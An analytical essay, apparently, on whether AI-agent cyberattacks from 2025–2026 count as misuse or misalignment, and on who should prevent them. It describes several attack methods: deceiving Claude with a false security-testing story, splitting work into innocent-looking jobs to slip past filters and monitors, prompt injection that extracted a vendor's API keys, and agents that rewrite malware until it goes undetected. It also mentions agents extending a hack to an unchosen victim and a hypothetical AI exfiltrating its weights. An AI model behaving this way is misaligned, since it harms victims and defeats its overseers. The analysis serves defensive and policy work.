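The operators also had to deceive Claude, which Anthropic trains to refuse such work. They claimed to be employees of security firms doing defensive testing, and each small job looked legitimate by itself. This makes the attack hard to classify as misalignment in Shah and colleagues' sense, which requires the system to know that it is acting against its developer's intentions. If Claude accepted the story, its cooperation was closer to a mistake. Claude also sometimes made mistakes that hindered the operators, such as reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so they had to check its results.

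Anthropic classified the campaign as misuse, and most of its response concerned the attackers. Over ten days it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for detecting hacking and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. The changes it announced did not include training Claude to recognize false stories, although the attackers used one to start the attack. Anthropic may have done such training without announcing it. The training would also have been difficult, because honest security testers make the same requests, and a model that distrusted all of them would be much less useful for defense.

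MITRE, a US nonprofit that keeps a public catalog of attackers' methods, also lists the event as a campaign in which human operators used AI agents. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. It concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stand out for how they organize their agents rather than for their technical skill, and it updated its classifiers to match. The company evidently studied what the agents did even though it called these cases misuse.

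### Fewer human decisions in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group was especially interested in military drones, but it also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

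In this part of the Russian operation, the group's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware. If any had, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until the products no longer recognized it. People set this rule and then stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. In the 2025 campaign, by contrast, a person had approved each move from scouting to attack.

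Victims used to gain some time whenever their security software began detecting a piece of malware. If AI agents can rewrite malware faster than security software can detect the new versions, more of the work of prevention falls on the company whose model does the rewriting, because that company can close the attackers' accounts.

One person can now work in a similar way. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies. *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the agents tried over 1,200 sites and that each success cost about $50.

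NorForge, the security company whose findings were the basis for these reports, also examined Cairn, a hacking system that takes a target and an objective and then coordinates the agents. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) found more than 20 exposed control panels that were probably malicious, but many others seemed to belong to legitimate testers, whose clients had presumably agreed to the attack. If an attacker and a tester send a model the same technical request, the request doesn't show whether the target consented. The developer would have to check that another way, such as by asking testers for proof of consent before giving them access.

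### Hijacked agents and stolen keys

AI agents read web pages, emails and files as they work, and may treat text in them as instructions. An attacker can therefore plant a command where an agent will find it, a technique called prompt injection. The person who runs the agent may not know about the attack.

Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who fed malicious instructions into an AI vendor's isolated environment for automatic testing. The instructions made it return the credentials it held, including the vendor's keys to models from several companies, and the criminal used those keys to fund further attacks. Over about four days, the criminal tried similar techniques on roughly 30 AI companies to gain access to an unreleased Claude model, but did not succeed.

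In this case the attacker set the goal and chose most of the means, while the vendor unintentionally supplied the access. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that the *user* instructs the system to cause, but the vendor gave no such instruction. Calling it misalignment could also mislead an engineer into trying to correct the system's goals, when it was quicker to deny the system access to valuable keys.

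Stolen keys can also lead investigators to the wrong person, because the attack appears to come from the key's owner, who also pays for the computing. Anthropic found one politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. A developer that treated this as ordinary misuse by a customer might punish a victim. The developer would still have to disable the key, but it would also need to warn the customer and issue a new one.

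### When the user is vague

No well-documented attack exactly matches Brown's request to "generate money quickly". In the closest case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to reach a goal that wasn't criminal. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* reports that the agents organized themselves into a "swarm" and considered the risks of attacking.

However, OpenAI had asked its agents to hack a practice target, while Brown never mentioned hacking. The attack shows that agents may extend a hacking task to a victim nobody chose. It is weaker evidence that they would turn an ordinary business request into a crime.

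A user who gives vague instructions may still intend harm. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports on a novice who breached 14 companies while the agents did the skilled work. Anthropic has seen experienced criminals give similarly vague instructions, such as telling an agent to use a stolen password or collect data from many targets, often without understanding the systems involved.

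Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed Brown much less when he set only the goal, so a criminal judged by prompts alone might gain some sympathy by leaving the details to the agent. An investigator would need other evidence of what the user wanted, such as what they did with the stolen data. If Brown had tried to return the money, that would be better evidence of his intentions than the wording of his request.

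When the user is innocent, the deployer is probably best placed to prevent the crime, because it decides which tools the agent gets and whether the agent can move money without approval.

### Agents released to act alone

Some people deliberately give up supervision. In November 2026, Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end with no human involved at any stage. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes the system behind it, which Google's researchers named "exploit_agent". It works roughly like this:

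1. The system watches for repairs to widely used software.
2. When a repair appears, it compares the old code with the new code and infers what was wrong.
3. It writes a program to exploit the flaw.
4. It runs that program against sites that have not yet installed the repair.

Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Even here, people made some of the decisions. Somebody built the system, and its configuration file had a place for the user to enter the keys for "auto-exploitation". They decided to let the system choose victims, though they may not have chosen each one themselves.

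Sysdig, a security company, had made a similar claim in July about an extortion attack that it named JADEPUFFER. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how an agent entered a server through a known flaw and then attacked a separate production database. When a login failed, the agent found the cause and sent a correction within 31 seconds. It encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

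CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* cautions that the agent did not complete every step. In September, Google said that it still had not observed an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Sysdig and Google may define autonomy differently. Sysdig could not see the operator's instructions and doesn't know where the agent got the database's main password, so a person may have done more than the traces show.

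JADEPUFFER also seems to involve a malfunction within the misuse. The agent generated an encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not recover the data even by paying. Extortionists usually want victims to believe that paying will get their data back. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is also a standard example from programmers' documentation, and the model may have reproduced it from its training data. If so, the agent's errors destroyed the victim's data and cost the criminal the ransom. But Clark also considers it possible that the operator controlled that address, and the operator may have wanted only to destroy the data.

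Repairing this malfunction would help only the criminal, because the agent would become better at collecting ransoms.

The security company WatchGuard added "Agentic" as a type of ransomware in its public tracker and "Agentic Threat Actor" as a type of attacker, because JADEPUFFER didn't fit the existing list. Sysdig defines an agentic threat actor as an operator whose ability to attack comes from an AI agent, so the term still involves a person, even though it sounds like the agency framing. The new entries may help defenders find similar attacks, but they don't give anyone a new duty.

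### Downloaded models

The safeguards Anthropic used in 2025 depended on the attackers sending their requests to Anthropic. If attackers download a model's weights and run the model on their own computers, the developer cannot read their requests, ban their accounts or withdraw the model.

The system that Google found is a partial example, because it combined locally hosted models with frontier ones. A company that hosted one of the frontier models could have cut off the hackers' access to it, but they might have continued with the local models, perhaps less effectively. Software that coordinates agents is also easy to obtain. Anthropic points out that public frameworks such as PentAGI give anyone who downloads them much of what the 2025 spies had to build themselves.

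The developer of an openly published model can best prevent misuse before publication, when it can test the model and decide whether to release the weights. Afterwards, the work falls mainly on people who had no part in that decision, including software makers and anyone who runs a website. They may have very little time. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after two flaws were repaired in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Most did not work, but a defender can't assume that in advance.

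### The five types compared

The answers in this grid are judgments about the cases above. The answers for the vague goal are based on Brown's robbery, because no real case fits well enough.

| Type of case | Who set the goal? | Who chose the means? | Who supplied the access? | Best placed to prevent it | Missed if filed only as misuse | Missed if filed only as misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
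| Directed attack (2025 espionage) | The state-linked group | The group approved break-ins; Claude chose techniques | Anthropic (model) and the group (tools) | The developer | Why the model accepted a false story | The people who told the story |
| Hijacked agent (AI vendor) | An outside attacker | The attacker, through planted instructions | The vendor, unintentionally | The deployer, here the vendor | The account holder is a victim | The attacker and the exposed keys |
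| Vague goal (Brown) | The user | The agent | The developer and deployer | The deployer | The agent's choice of a crime | Unnecessary tools and a careless user |
| Agent released to act alone (exploit_agent) | The hackers | Mostly the agent | The hackers and the models' suppliers | Companies hosting the models | The agent may continue after an arrest | The decision to leave it unsupervised |
| Downloaded weights | The attacker | The attacker, the agent or both | Whoever published the weights | The developer before release; defenders afterwards | The decision to publish | The model may have obeyed perfectly |

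A person set the goal in every row, which is probably why these cases are so often classified as misuse. But in four of the five rows that person wanted the harm, so they can't be expected to prevent it. Punishment may deter later attackers, but only those whom a police force can identify and reach.

The column on access is the most useful for finding a repair because it shows who could have withheld a tool, a key or a model, whatever the attacker intended. It can also make that party look more at fault than it is. Anthropic supplied the model to the spies much as it does to every other customer, and whether it should have done more depends on what it could have noticed. Civil courts ask a similar question when a developer argues that a criminal's intervening act breaks the chain of causation.

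### DeepMind's advice to combine safeguards

Shah and colleagues expect mixed cases, such as a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it exfiltrate its weights. They advise developers to start with the safeguards for each risk area involved, and say future research should look for measures specific to the combination.

In that example, safeguards against either the person or the model might be enough to stop the theft. A company that classified the case only as misuse might watch the person closely but still trust the model.

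The advice works well for the 2025 espionage campaign, where better detection of criminal customers and a model that is harder to deceive would both help. Grey and Segerie argue more generally that most real AI risks combine several causes, so isolated safety measures often fall short.

Combining safeguards can give false confidence, however. Suppose, hypothetically, that a filter on requests misses 20% of attacks and a monitor on the agent's actions also misses 20%. If they fail independently, only 4% of attacks get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But if attackers split their work into innocent-looking jobs, the same trick may defeat both safeguards, and as many as 20% of attacks could get through. The 2025 spies used this trick, so a developer should test its safeguards together against one determined attacker.

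Hijacked agents show why harm that combines misuse and malfunction may need measures of its own. Checking the user's identity does not help, because the user is honest. Training the agent to want what its user wants helps only if the agent can tell the user's instructions from text that a stranger planted. Strictly separating the two, or cutting off the agent's access to secrets while it reads untrusted material, would address the problem more directly. Neither measure is clearly a way of stopping bad users or of correcting bad models.

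The advice also leaves open how to get both sets of safeguards in place when they belong to different organizations, as they do in most of the cases above. A single developer can assign both sets to its own staff, but separate organizations have no common manager who can tell them all to act.

### One owner or several?

Making one party responsible for each case would avoid that problem. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way to choose that party. He argues that because an independent party can make promises only about its own behavior, responsibility lies "downstream", with whoever accepts and acts on what others offer, much as the person catching a ball decides whether to catch it. In his account, the language model is responsible for how it responds to a prompt, the agent built around it is responsible for acting on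 that response, and the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility.

Holding the owner responsible gives a clear answer for the hijacked vendor, which owned the system and decided which keys it could reach. It also works fairly well for Brown, who chose to leave an agent running. It doesn't help with the spies and the extortionist, who owned their agents and may deserve all the blame but can't be relied on to fix anything. Holding only the owner responsible would also excuse the developer, the only party that could have closed their accounts.

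Burgess applies his principle with some flexibility. He thinks that in complicated cases investigators will more often reach a compromise among several parties than find a single culprit, and that evidence of negligence could shift the blame. He writes mainly about who is responsible for past harm, not who must prevent the next attack.

A party with sole responsibility for a case can also lack the information it needs. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see only how the spies used Claude. The novice who breached 14 companies used both Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so each developer probably saw only part of what he was doing. Either would have needed the other's records to understand the whole case.

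Sharing the duty has the opposite weakness. Each developer might assume that the other had noticed the novice, and both might expect the 14 companies to protect themselves. Every party could then blame another for not using a safeguard. When the criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies with one technique, each company was responsible for its own systems. A quick warning from the first victim could have helped all the others, but a general duty to "share responsibility" would not have made it clear that the victim should send one.

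A more workable arrangement would share the risk but give each task to one named party, so that each party knows which failure it has to answer for. After the theft of the vendor's keys, for example, the companies that issued them could disable them, the vendor could remove the new keys from its test environment, and whoever noticed the theft first could be required to tell the others. These tasks would be the same whether the event was misuse or misalignment.

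Somebody would still have to check that the others had acted. For a hosted model, the developer is a reasonable choice, because it can cut off the attack immediately and often knows which customers are affected. But it would have a conflict of interest if its weak safeguards had contributed to the attack, so a regulator might need the power to take over. With downloaded weights, the developer may never learn about the attack, and the victims may not know which model the attacker used. That probably leaves only a national cybersecurity agency to coordinate the response, though it can't switch the model off either.
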